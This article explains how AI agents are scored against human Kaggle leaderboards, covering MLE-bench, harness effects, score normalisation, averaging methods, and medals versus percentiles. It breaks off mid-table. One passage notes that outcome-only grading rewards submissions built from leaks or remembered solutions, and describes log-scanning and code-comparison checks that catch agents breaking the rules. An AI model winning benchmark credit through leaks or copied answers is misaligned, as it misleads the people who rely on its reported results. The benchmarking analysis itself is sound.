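# Comparing AI agents with human competition leaderboards

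## What does it mean to place an AI agent on a human leaderboard?

A competition leaderboard is a list of entrants ordered by score. Developers of AI systems often use these lists to describe what a system can do, reporting that it would have won a medal on the contest site Kaggle, beaten some percentage of the human entrants, or earned a certain rating in programming contests. Outsiders can understand sixteenth place among 3,330 teams more easily than an error of 0.11 on some data set. But assigning a system a place takes several steps, and what readers can infer from the place depends on how each step was carried out.

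Kaggle hosts data science and machine learning contests. The organiser of a contest publishes a data set and a question about it, such as whether a satellite radar image shows an iceberg or a ship. Teams train models on the examples whose answers the organiser has released, use the models to predict the answers for the rest, and upload the predictions. Kaggle scores the uploads, ranks the teams, and gives bronze, silver and gold medals to those near the top.

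### The entrant

An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps without human help, using tools such as a code interpreter. It consists of a language model, which by itself only produces text, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In a Kaggle contest, the harness gives the model the contest description, runs the program the model writes, returns the output or error message, and prompts the model for a better version, perhaps hundreds of times.

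The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with three harnesses on the same 75 Kaggle contests. The model won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle, compared with 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are general-purpose. The general-purpose harnesses did worse partly because they tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out or it had generated 500 candidate solutions.

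Smaller changes to the harness also affect results. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied only how an agent stored the record of its earlier attempts. Keeping a short digest of every attempt, instead of dropping the oldest ones as the baseline did, raised the average result on ten contests by 7.9% with gpt-oss-120b and by 1.6% with the stronger gpt-6-sol. A place on a leaderboard therefore belongs to a model and a harness together, and a headline that names only the model is incomplete.

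### How a contest produces a ranking

Every contest has a scoring function, the rule that turns a submission into a number. It may measure error, accuracy, the length of a route, or something specific to the field the data came from.

Kaggle contests usually have two leaderboards. The public leaderboard shows the standings while the contest runs, and teams can often submit to it up to five times a day. The private leaderboard uses data that the organiser holds back until the end, and it decides the final places. Contests use both because a team that makes a hundred submissions and keeps whichever scores best on the public leaderboard has partly fitted its model to chance features of the public data. Chan and colleagues found signs of this in Kaggle submissions, so they compare agents with the private leaderboard only.

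Both leaderboards use outcome-only grading, in which the score depends only on the submitted result. Process grading also considers how the entrant reached that result, through logs, code, the number of actions or written reasoning, much as a mathematics exam may give marks for working. In practice the two can mix a little. MLE-bench, built by Chan and colleagues, scores by outcome, but its rules forbid an agent to write predictions by hand or look up published solutions. It includes one tool that searches the agent's logs for breaches and another that compares its code with leading Kaggle notebooks. These checks can get an entry disqualified, but they do not affect the score of an entry that passes.

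A developer can place an agent on a human leaderboard in two ways. In a live entry, the agent competes alongside the human entrants while the contest runs. In a retrospective entry, the developer scores the agent on a finished contest and inserts the result into the old ranking. A live entry gives the cleaner comparison, since everyone faces the same test data and no winner has yet published a solution. But the developer has to wait for a contest to open and then gets a single result from it. With finished contests, the developer can test an agent on dozens of problems at once and repeat the tests the next week with a different model.

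### A retrospective entry, step by step

Chan and colleagues at OpenAI announced MLE-bench on October 10, 2024. They started with 5,673 finished contests in Kaggle's public records, dropped those organised by community members (which Kaggle vets less strictly), and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 that resembled present-day machine learning work and whose grading they could reproduce. For each one they stored the description, the data, a grading program and a copy of the private leaderboard.

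The iceberg question above comes from one of the 75, a contest sponsored by the energy company Statoil, and it shows how an entry works.

1. The developer prepares a test set. Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret even after a contest has closed, so Chan and colleagues usually had to carve a new test set out of the public training data, by default a tenth of it, and hide those answers from the agent. For Statoil the new test set holds 321 images and leaves 1,283 for training. (In a few contests the organiser had released the original answers and no rebuilding was necessary.) Where there is a rebuilt test set, the agent and the humans answered questions of the same kind but not the same questions.

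2. The agent works on the problem. It gets the description and the data in an isolated computing environment, with one graphics processor and at most 24 hours. It can ask a local server whether its submission has the right format. The server replies that the file is valid or returns an error message, but gives no score.

3. The agent submits a CSV file, which is a table in plain text. For Statoil the table gives, for each of the 321 images, the probability that the image shows an iceberg.

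4. A grading program on the developer's own machine compares the file with the hidden answers and computes the contest's score.

5. The developer looks up where that score would have fallen on the stored private leaderboard. Tam and colleagues list the relevant line for Statoil: of 3,330 teams, the sixteenth was the last to qualify for gold, with a score of 0.11374, where lower is better. An agent that scores 0.110 therefore counts as a gold medallist, "as if the agent were participating in the competition at the time", in the words of Chan and colleagues.

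They ran this procedure on all 75 contests, at least three times for each agent. Their main measure was the percentage of attempts that earned a medal of any colour. Their best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview in the AIDE harness, reached 16.9%. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents had passed 60% by early 2026, and *ScienceFlow* (ScienceFlow Team at Huawei, 2026) later reported 70.2% for the team's own agent. However, the list in the benchmark's code repository, *mle bench*, marks some of the highest scores for known leaks, meaning information in the contest material that gives away the answers.

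### Why raw scores cannot be averaged

Averaging the 75 scores does not work, though it would be simpler than using medals. Two common scoring functions show why.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer, averaged over all cases. A log loss of 0 is perfect, and larger numbers are worse. If an event happens, a forecast of 90% gives a log loss of 0.105, and a forecast of 1% gives 4.6.

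Tam and colleagues collected the fixed points of the scale for ten MLE-bench contests, five of which appear below. The "do-nothing" score is what an entrant gets without learning anything about the individual cases, for example by giving the same probability for every image.

| Contest | Scoring function | Better is | Do-nothing | Last gold place | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-whale calls in audio clips | AUC | higher | 0.5 | 0.98961 | 1 |
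| Statoil icebergs | log loss | lower | 0.69314 | 0.11374 | 0 |
| Which chatbot answer people preferred | log loss | lower | 1.096 | 0.98392 | 0 |
| Cleaning scanned documents | root-mean-square error | lower | 0.26461 | 0.01794 | 0 |
| Similarity of patent phrases | Pearson correlation | higher | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |

Suppose one agent barely reaches gold in both the whale contest and the iceberg contest. Its average score is (0.98961 + 0.11374) / 2, or about 0.55. A second agent does nothing in either contest and averages (0.5 + 0.69314) / 2, or about 0.60. If a higher average counts as better, the second agent ranks above the first.

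Reversing the sign of the log loss fixes only that example. The iceberg and chatbot contests use the same scoring function in the same direction, but a given improvement means very different things in them. The gap between doing nothing and winning gold is 0.579 in the iceberg contest and 0.112 in the chatbot contest, presumably because human preferences are hard to predict and even the best teams did not get far. Cutting the log loss by 0.1 covers about a sixth of the gap in the iceberg contest and nearly nine tenths of it in the chatbot contest.

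Contests scored in physical units distort an average of raw scores even more. If an agent shortens a delivery route from 1,200 km to 1,188 km, that 1% change shifts the raw sum by 12, while the entire range of AUC from worst to best is 1. The route contest would almost entirely determine the average. Chan and colleagues publish raw scores for each contest but say they are hard to aggregate. *ScienceFlow* also publishes raw scores and warns against comparing them across tasks. Combining many contests into a single figure requires converting the scores first, for example by counting medals.

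### What "gold-medal level" assumes

Someone who reads that an agent performs at gold-medal level and concludes that it is about as good as a gold medallist has made three separate inferences. Any one of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

Scores from different contests have to be put on a comparable scale. A medal count treats gold in the whale-call contest and gold in the iceberg contest as equal successes, although the last gold place was tenth of 129 teams in the first and sixteenth of 3,330 in the second. These may mark a similar level of achievement, as Kaggle's medal rules are meant to do, but that is an assumption. Another way of converting the scores could reverse the order of two agents on the same set of submissions.

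The agent and the humans must also have competed under comparable conditions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that human contestants often have weeks or months where the agent has 24 hours, which favours the humans, while the agent can use methods that had not been invented when some of the older contests ran. Feedback differs as well, even from one study to another. In the standard MLE-bench set-up the agent never sees a score from the grader, whereas Tam and colleagues returned one after each of 100 attempts. Since some of these differences help the agent and others hurt it, a reader cannot correct for them by applying a fixed adjustment to the rank. Differing conditions also complicate comparisons between agents. *Praxist* (2026), which describes another agent for Kaggle problems, keeps its results apart from the public MLE-bench leaderboard because the entries there come from different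 run conventions.

Even if the scale and the conditions are both fine, researchers still need to show that an agent's rank reflects the same ability as a person's. A person who wins gold on Kaggle has normally learned to inspect data, distrust a lucky validation result and deliver a program that runs. The contest measures none of these skills directly, but a medal is evidence of them because they tend to occur together in people.

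A high rank may not imply the same skills in an agent as it does in a person. In the first MLE-bench results, o1-preview averaged seven gold medals over the 75 contests, and Kaggle requires five for Grandmaster, its highest title. Yet the agent failed to produce a valid submission in more than one in six attempts, although it had a tool for checking the format, and it beat the median human entry in only 29.4% of attempts. A human Grandmaster would be unlikely to have that record. Newer agents that win medals in 70% of contests must be far more consistent, since they beat the median in at least those contests. But a grader that checks only the outcome still gives the same gold medal whether a submission came from careful modelling, a leak or a remembered solution. In the last two cases, the rank is no evidence of the skills that people need to earn it.

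## How can scores in different units be put on one scale?

Researchers usually combine an AUC with a log loss by rescaling both, so that two agreed levels of performance become 0 and 1. If s is the raw score, and low and high are the raw scores at the two levels, the rescaled score is

(s − low) / (high − low)

This is linear normalisation, with low and high as its reference points. The result is the share of the distance from low to high that an entrant has covered, and it can exceed 1 or fall below 0. The formula also works when smaller scores are better, because both differences turn negative and the signs cancel. If low is the do-nothing score and high is the score of the last gold place, the iceberg agent with a log loss of 0.110 gets (0.110 − 0.69314) / (0.11374 − 0.69314), or 1.006. An agent that does nothing gets 0, so it no longer earns credit for that when the rescaled scores are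 averaged.

Most published schemes use this arithmetic or something close to it. They differ in which reference scores they set to 0 and 1, and that choice can determine which of two agents scores higher.

### Choosing the reference points

The method spread through AI research with video games. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained a system called DQN on 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, while a score in Video Pinball can reach tens of thousands. Mnih and colleagues set 0% at the score of random play and 100% at the average score of a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN scored 1,327%. DQN scored above 75%, which they treated as comparable to the human,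 in 29 of the 49 games.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) objected that the tester was a poor measure of human ability because human records are far higher than the tester's scores. They proposed the world record as the upper reference point. The Breakout record is 864 points, and on that scale the same DQN result becomes (401.2 − 1.7) / (864 − 1.7), or 46%. By these measures, DQN played Breakout thirteen times as well as the tester but less than half as well as the record holder. Comparing an agent with a Kaggle leaderboard involves the same choice of human reference, which can be the median team or the winner.

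Tam and colleagues cite the Atari score as the model for their gold-normalised score, which sets the do-nothing submission at 0 and the last gold place at 100. They chose gold over a perfect score because the gap between the two varies so much between contests. If a perfect score were set at 100 instead, the last gold place would score 10 in the contest on chatbot preferences and 99.7 in a May 2022 contest on tabular data.

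Anchoring at gold fixes this, but some contests leave much more room above 100 than others, and Tam and colleagues do not cap scores there. A perfect submission would earn just over 100 points in the tabular contest and about 980 in the chatbot contest. Lowering the log loss in the chatbot contest from 0.984 to just 0.950 would earn an agent 130 points, enough to make up for a score of 70 in another contest of equal weight.

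The two reference points that set the scale don't have to involve a human. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) compared ten openly available models on four Kaggle contests with tabular data, and gave 0 to the worst model and 1 to the best. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, gives 0 to a starting solution and 1 to an expert's solution.

*NatureBench* (2026), a set of 90 tasks that a team at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University drew from papers in Nature-family journals, measures agents against the best published result. For each test the team computes a relative gap

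g = ± (m − best) / |best|

where m is the agent's score, best is the published score, and the sign makes larger values better. An agent that matches the paper gets 0, and the team counts a task as clearly surpassed when g averages above 0.1.

Dividing by the published result adds a second reference point, a raw score of zero, because g equals m/best − 1 where higher is better. Zero is an odd reference point for AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. If the published AUC is 0.95, guessing gives a gap of −0.47, while a perfect model gets only +0.05. No agent could clear the 0.1 mark on such a test, or on any metric with a maximum of 1 if the published result exceeds about 0.909. In the benchmark's relational-reasoning tasks, none of the twelve models ever cleared the mark, although ten of them matched the published result on 60% of the tasks. A ceiling of this kind would produce that pattern, though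 it may have other causes.

For errors, where lower is better, g equals 1 − m/best. An agent that halves the best published error gets 0.5, and one that doubles it gets −1. The score can rise to 1, at zero error, and has no lower limit.

### One metric, three contests

Contests that share a metric show what normalisation does when the units are already the same. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the medal thresholds and the median team's score for 21 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench. Three of these, all scored by AUC, asked teams to recognise toxic comments, to recognise insults, and to predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit would succeed. With an AUC of 0.5 set to zero and the gold threshold set to one, the median team's normalised scores are as follows.

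| Contest | Median team | Gold threshold | Calculation | Normalised score of the median team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Toxic Comments | 0.9808 | 0.9874 | 0.4808 / 0.4874 | 0.99 |
| Detecting Insults | 0.7784 | 0.8332 | 0.2784 / 0.3332 | 0.84 |
| Random Acts of Pizza | 0.5996 | 0.9791 | 0.0996 / 0.4791 | 0.21 |

The median team gets a score of 0.99 in one contest and 0.21 in another. An agent that matched the median team in all three contests would average 0.68. That average depends mostly on which contests are included, so it does not mean the agent is 68% of the way to gold-medal ability.

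The normalised score depends on both how good an entry is and how close together the competitors' scores were. In Jigsaw, bronze began at 0.9864 and gold at 0.9874, a gap of only 0.001. In the pizza contest, silver began at 0.7648 and gold at 0.9791, but that gold threshold is suspect because the contest had a leak (discussed in a later section). Replacing it with the silver threshold raises the median team's normalised score from 0.21 to 0.38, and replacing it with the bronze threshold, 0.6921, raises the score to 0.52. A few anomalous entries at the top of an old leaderboard can therefore lower the normalised score of every entry measured against it.

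### How moving the zero can reverse a ranking

Changing the reference points can change how agents rank across several contests, because it changes how much weight each contest carries. It does not change their order within a single contest.

Fang and colleagues compare MLZero, the agent they built at Amazon, with the results that Chan and colleagues had reported for OpenHands. Jigsaw, Detecting Insults and the contest on right-whale calls serve as examples here. In the right-whale contest, the median team had an AUC of 0.8652 and gold began at 0.9896. The upper reference point is the gold threshold in every column. Zero is an AUC of 0.5 in the middle columns and the median team's score in the last two.

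| Contest | Raw AUC: MLZero | Raw AUC: OpenHands | Zero at chance: MLZero | Zero at chance: OpenHands | Zero at median team: MLZero | Zero at median team: OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.636 | −1.485 |
| Insults | 0.936 | 0.884 | 1.309 | 1.152 | 2.876 | 1.927 |
| Whale calls | 0.625 | 0.914 | 0.255 | 0.846 | −1.931 | 0.392 |
| Mean | | | 0.853 | 0.988 | 0.527 | 0.278 |

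The same predictions put OpenHands ahead when zero is set at chance, but put MLZero ahead by a factor of nearly two when zero is set at the median team's score. The reversal comes from Jigsaw, where MLZero's AUC is 0.014 higher than OpenHands's. Setting zero at chance, an AUC of 0.5, makes the scale 0.4874 long, so that difference counts as 0.03. Setting zero at the median team's score shortens the scale to 0.0066, so the same difference counts as 2.1.

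These three contests were chosen to illustrate the point, not to show which agent is better. Over all 21 contests, Fang and colleagues find MLZero well ahead. Both choices of zero are defensible. Chance is the natural zero for measuring how much an agent has learned from the data, and the median team is the natural zero for comparing the agent with people. Readers who see only a benchmark's final mean can't tell which of these it measures.

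### Equal steps that are not equally hard

Linear normalisation gives equal gains equal weight anywhere on the scale. A gain from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 1.0, even if anyone can make the first in an afternoon and only a few teams in the world can make the second.

The Jigsaw figures show how misleading the linear scale can be. The median team scores 0.99 on it, almost level with the gold medallists, yet would have to remove about a third of its mistakes to win gold. Its AUC of 0.9808 means that its model puts 1.92% of all pairs of comments in the wrong order, compared with 1.26% at the gold threshold. Most teams did not reach that threshold. In Detecting Insults, the median team scores much lower on the linear scale, at 0.84, but would have to remove only about a quarter of its mistakes.

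Agents also improve more slowly as they approach gold. In the runs of Tam and colleagues, averaged over models and set-ups, the first 50 attempts at a contest raised the gold-normalised score of the best solution by 41.6 points, and the next 50 raised it by only 2.9. If effort is any measure of difficulty, a point near gold is worth many points near the start. This complicates their finding that a better record of earlier attempts helped the weakest model most. The strongest model began at 93.2 and the weakest at 70.5, so the strongest model's smaller gain might have been harder to achieve.

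A researcher could instead use a curved scale, such as the logarithm of the error, on which each halving of the error counts the same. That would suit Jigsaw better, but it would give absurd results in contests where a perfect score is within reach, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Several contests on Fang and colleagues' list have a gold threshold that rounds to a perfect score. No formula can measure difficulty from the raw score alone. The spread of human results gives some evidence of difficulty, which is one reason to use ranks and medals despite their faults.

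### Extreme values

When the human and random reference scores are close together, an ordinary difference in raw score becomes an enormous normalized score. In Video Pinball, the human tester of Mnih and colleagues scored 17,298, barely more than the 16,257 of random play. DQN scored 42,684, which normalizes to 2,539%. An agent with this result in Video Pinball and 0% in nineteen other games would average 127%, well above the human level of 100%.

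Errors cause the opposite problem because they have no upper limit. In a Kaggle contest on predicting New York taxi fares, the gold threshold was an error of 2.83, and OpenHands submitted predictions with an error of 1,053. The relative gap used by *NatureBench* would be about −371. Even if the agent matched the gold threshold in twenty other contests, its mean over all 21 would be −17.6.

The benchmark's actual results show a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best median gap of the twelve models, −0.007, so it came within 1% of the published result on a typical task, but its mean gap of −4.54 ranked sixth. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best mean gap, −2.02, but its median was worse (−0.061), and it matched the published result on 36.7% of tasks, compared with 47.8% for Opus 4.7. Because a few very poor results determine the order by mean, the benchmark ranks models by the share of tasks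 on which they match or surpass the published result, and uses the median as a supplement.

The rule for missing results makes the mean even harder to interpret. An agent without a valid submission gets −1 for the task, but a valid submission can score far below −1, so an agent can score higher by failing to submit. GPT-5.5 had a mean of −3.14 over the tasks it validly completed, and including its failures raised the mean to −2.81. Failures also raised the mean of every other model in the table that had any.

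One way to contain such values is to use the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. It suits metrics without a natural limit, such as how many times faster a program has become. If x is the number of doublings in speed, an unchanged program gets 0.5, one that runs twice as fast gets 0.73, four times as fast 0.88, and sixteen times as fast 0.98. A slowdown, however large, lowers the score by no more than 0.5. The drawback is that the scale hardly distinguishes between very strong results: another fourfold gain, from sixteen to sixty-four times, adds less than 0.02. The researcher also still has to choose which result gets 0.5 and how steeply the curve rises around it, and these choices serve the same purpose as low and high.

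Another option is to report each metric in its own unit. In *JANUS*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this for three tasks on which they tested their research agent, measured in bits per byte, speed-up and correlation. On MLS-Bench-Lite, a set of 30 machine learning research tasks, they averaged normalised scores but also reported how often each agent beat the human-made solutions supplied with the tasks. Their best system had a mean score of 49.78. It beat the median human solution on 93.3% of the tasks and every human solution on 63.3%. From the mean alone, a reader might have thought the system was about half as good as people.

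### When another model joins the pool

Pinchuk scores each model relative to the best and worst models in the study. Each of the ten models made five successful runs on each contest with each of three time limits (4, 10 and 20 minutes). Pinchuk took the median of the five runs, gave the worst model 0 and the best model 1, and placed the others in proportion between them. For the final score, he took each model's best normalised result on each contest and averaged these results across the four contests. He notes that the scores depend on the range of performance observed in the study.

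Removing one weak model can greatly change another model's scaled score. In a contest on bank customers, under the 20-minute limit, the best model had an AUC of 0.928 and one of the weak models had 0.813, while the stronger models clustered above 0.92. If 0.813 was the lowest score, a model with an AUC of 0.924 gets a scaled score of 0.97. If the weak model is removed and the new minimum is 0.920, the same model gets 0.50.

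The scale also stretches differences too small to matter. In another of the four contests, many of the models had errors within a few ten-thousandths of the best, 0.0562. The best model still gets 1 and the worst 0, however close they are, so this contest can affect the final average as much as one in which the models differ substantially.

Adding a model to the pool can even reverse the order of two others. In this invented example with two contests, the pool contains models A, B and C before D is added.

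| Model | Contest 1 | Contest 2 | Mean before D joins | Mean after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.30 | | 0.13 |

Before D joins, A is the worst model in contest 2, so it gets 0 there and trails B overall. D does so badly in contest 2 that A's 0.76 looks fairly good by comparison, and A overtakes B even though nobody reran either model.

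This matters little if a study compares a fixed set of models once, as Pinchuk's does, but it is a serious defect in a public leaderboard that accepts new entries every month, because last month's scores stop being valid. Reference points from a closed human contest do not change when new models are added.

### Averaging across tasks

Scores on a common scale still have to be combined across contests. The arithmetic mean is the obvious method, but it lets a high score in one contest offset a low one in another. The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. The median takes the middle score. Average rank uses only whether an agent came first, second or third in each contest. For MLZero and OpenHands in the three contests above, with zero at chance, these methods give the following results.

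| Method | MLZero | OpenHands | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.853 | 0.988 | OpenHands |
| Geometric mean | 0.693 | 0.980 | OpenHands |
| Median | 0.995 | 0.966 | MLZero |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | MLZero |

MLZero won two contests narrowly and lost one badly. The two means reflect the size of that loss, and the other two methods do not. The right method depends on how much harm a failure would do. Someone who wants an agent to run unattended on whatever tasks come up should worry about the whale contest, but someone who will check the output and discard a bad model can mostly ignore it.

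The **geometric mean** is the usual choice for averaging ratios. If one program becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which suggests a gain, while the geometric mean is 1. The geometric mean is also less sensitive to a few huge speed-ups. Tam and colleagues use it for KernelBench, which tests agents on writing code for graphics processors and scores them by the speed-up over a standard version.

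With the geometric mean, the ranking of agents also doesn't depend on whether a score of 1 means bronze, gold or the world record. If the lower reference point stays fixed, moving the upper one divides every agent's score in that contest by the same number, so all the geometric means change by the same factor. Moving the lower reference point, however, can still change the ranking. The method also needs positive scores. A single zero makes the whole result zero, and negative scores, which any agent below the lower reference point will have, make it meaningless.

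**Median and interquartile mean.** The median limits the influence of extreme scores, but an agent could improve greatly on almost half the tasks without changing it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, criticized the reporting of Atari results for this reason. They were also concerned that medians over a few training runs vary a lot by chance. They recommended the interquartile mean, which pools all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. They also asked researchers to report an uncertainty range with it.

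An agent might score 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.3, 1.5 and 25.4 on eight tasks, where 25.4 is roughly DQN's Video Pinball result. The mean is 3.75, which depends so heavily on the 25.4 that it gives almost no information about the other seven scores. The median is 0.70. The interquartile mean averages the middle four scores, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.3, which gives 0.75. If the agent's 0.3 drops to 0.1, the median stays at 0.70 but the interquartile mean falls to 0.70.

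The interquartile mean is a good tool for deciding which of two training methods works better. It is less suited to judging whether an agent has reached human level, because it discards the lowest quarter of scores, which is where the agent's failures are. DQN, for example, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored over 4,000 points, and the interquartile mean would leave that game out.

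**Rank aggregation.** *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposed combining rankings instead of putting scores on a common scale. Its method ranks the systems on each task, then uses techniques from election theory to find the overall order that agrees best with all the rankings. On several language benchmarks, this led to different conclusions about the leading systems than averaging the scores did. The method needs no reference points and no assumption about how much a given difference in the metric matters, and it treats a score of −371 the same as any other last place.

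Fang and colleagues use the simplest version, the average rank, and give invalid results the worst rank. Over the 21 contests, MLZero averages 1.43, AIDE 2.36, OpenHands 2.93 and MLAB 3.29. But average ranks also depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose A beats B in two contests out of three, so that A averages 1.33 and B 1.67. Two new models join, finish behind both in the first two contests, and land between B and A in the third. A now has ranks 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B still averages 1.67. B now ranks ahead of A, although A still beats B in two contests out of three. Counting head-to-head wins avoids the problem in this case, but the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

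Ranking agents against each other also doesn't show how they compare with people. MLZero's average rank of 1.43 means that it usually beat three other agents, but all three could have been far below or far above the median human.

Averaging the scores also requires choosing weights, which is easy to overlook because every average has them. Pinchuk counts his four contests equally. In their main comparison of harness designs, Tam and colleagues count a contest twice if Chan and colleagues had judged that an experienced engineer would need two to ten hours to produce a sensible solution, and once if it would take less than two hours. This is reasonable, but it also doubles the weight of the chatbot contest, where scores can go far above 100.

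A separate test by Tam and colleagues, who ran three harnesses with the same model on 22 easier contests, shows how much all these decisions matter. Their own harness, MLEvolver, reached a gold-normalised score of 98.1 but won gold in only 10 contests. The scale gives almost full marks for coming close to gold, and results above gold in some contests can make up for misses in others. MLEvolver's lead over AIDE was 1.4% by this score and 42.9% by the number of gold medals. The choice of measure also changes the order of the other two harnesses. AIDE scored about 96.7 and OpenEvolve, an open-source harness, about 95.6, but OpenEvolve won 14 medals of any colour and AIDE 13.

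## What do medals and percentiles show, and what do they hide?

Medals and percentiles are both based on an agent's rank, so researchers who use them do not have to choose reference points for the scores. If a submission would have finished sixteenth among 3,330 teams, it does not matter whether the contest measured AUC, log loss or kilometres, because ranking only requires knowing which of two scores is better. However, a rank does not show how far apart the scores were, and it depends on who else entered.

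### How a rank becomes a medal or a percentile

Kaggle sets its medal cut-offs by the number of teams in the contest. Chan and colleagues apply the same rules to agents, and extend them to contests where Kaggle awarded no medals.

| Medal | Up to 99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | top 10% | top 10 | top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams | top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |
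| Silver | top 20% | top 20% | top 50 | top 5% |
| Bronze | top 40% | top 40% | top 100 | top 10% |

The iceberg contest has 3,330 teams and awards gold to the top 16, silver down to 166th place and bronze down to 333rd. A contest with 50 teams awards gold down to fifth place, silver to tenth and bronze to twentieth. In the small contest, 40% of teams win a medal and 10% win gold, compared with 10% and 0.5% in the large one. Treating these medals as equal makes sense if the extra teams in a large contest are mostly weak, but if they are as good as the rest, gold is far harder to win there.

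A percentile is simpler, since it is just the share of entries that a submission beats. Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, a collection of more than 200 Kaggle contests for training and testing agents, use a version called the HumanRank score. If a submission takes position p among N entries, its score on that leaderboard is

s = 1 − p / N

Qiang and colleagues compute s separately for the public and private leaderboards, then average the two to avoid a bias towards either. An entry that would place 16th on the private iceberg leaderboard and 100th on the public one gets (0.995 + 0.970) / 2, or about 0.983. But an agent that never saw a public score will tend to place too low on the public leaderboard, because the human teams could tune their entries to it.

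Qiang and colleagues chose HumanRank over medals because they wanted a reward for training agents, and medals are too coarse for that. An agent that climbs from 2,500th place to 500th in the iceberg contest still wins no medal, but its HumanRank on that leaderboard rises from 0.25 to 0.85. The same formula also works for any contest metric. Among the eight models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest HumanRank in every group of contests. It averaged 62% on the easier contests from MLE-bench and between 38% and 43% on the groups for tables, text and images.

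The share of contests in which an agent beats the median human entry is an even coarser measure. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses it alongside medals and HumanRank, and counts only scores strictly better than the median.

### Crowded leaderboards

Hundreds of teams can finish with almost the same score. In the Jigsaw contest, more than 400 of the 4,539 teams finished between the gold threshold (19th place) and the bronze threshold (about 450th), a gap of 0.0010 AUC. A model at the bronze threshold would need to make only 7% fewer mistakes to win gold. Rerunning the same program with a different random seed might change its score by that much.

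A contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs is more extreme. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 150 of the contest's 1,221 teams share a perfect AUC of 1.0000. Gold ends at 12th place, silver at 61st and bronze at 122nd, so every medal requires a perfect score. A submission that scores 0.99996, misordering one pair of images in 25,000, wins nothing. A perfect submission wins gold, so no score can win silver or bronze.

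Percentiles have the opposite problem here. The submission with 0.99996 and the perfect one both beat 87.7% of the teams, because the perfect one ties with the other 150, but only the perfect one gets a gold medal. HumanRank needs a rule for such ties, since the perfect submission gets 0.999 if it is ranked first among the tied teams and 0.877 if it is ranked last.

In a contest on English text normalisation, which means converting written text into the words a person would speak, Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. This 2.6-point gain in accuracy raises the rank by 41 percentile points. It also cuts the share of errors from 3.6% to 1.0%, so the better program makes less than a third as many mistakes, and the percentile may be more informative than the accuracy here. In Jigsaw, a far smaller improvement separates bronze from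 gold. Readers can't tell from a change in rank alone how much performance improved, so the raw scores are worth publishing too.

Because percentiles ignore the size of the gaps between scores, they can also put agents in a different order than a score-based measure would. Besides HumanRank, Qiang and colleagues report a measure based on the ratio between each model's score and the best model's score. On the tabular contests, DeepSeek-R1 was second of the eight models by HumanRank, at 38.1%, but last by the ratio measure. This can happen when a model beats many human teams with similar scores in some contests and falls far behind the best model in others.

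### Medals or percentiles?

Ko and colleagues had to choose between medals and percentiles. They trained a small model, MLE-World, to predict the printed output of a machine learning program without running it, and used the predictions to help the agent AIDE decide which programs to run. They compared plain AIDE with five ways of using the predictions on 17 of the 22 easiest MLE-bench contests. Each method attempted each contest three times, which gave 51 submissions per method and 306 in all.

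Medals did little to separate the methods. Twelve of the 17 contests never yielded a gold, and nine never yielded any medal, so differences in how agents performed in those nine did not affect the medal rate. In Detecting Insults, which had a field of 50 teams, 17 of the 18 submissions won gold, accounting for more than half of the 31 golds in the whole experiment. Since nearly every submission won gold there, that contest did not separate the methods either. The comparison of gold medals therefore depended on the other 14 golds, which came from four contests, and one lucky attempt moved a method's gold rate by two percentage points.

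Three of the six methods show how much the results depend on the measure. Fusion has the language model merge several candidate programs into one, and Pairwise has a model compare candidates two at a time.

| | Plain AIDE | Pairwise | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medals in 51 attempts | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Medals of any colour | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| No valid submission | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean percentile, failures counted as 0 | 36.9 | 42.8 | 47.2 |
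| Mean percentile of valid submissions only | 47.0 | 46.4 | 49.1 |

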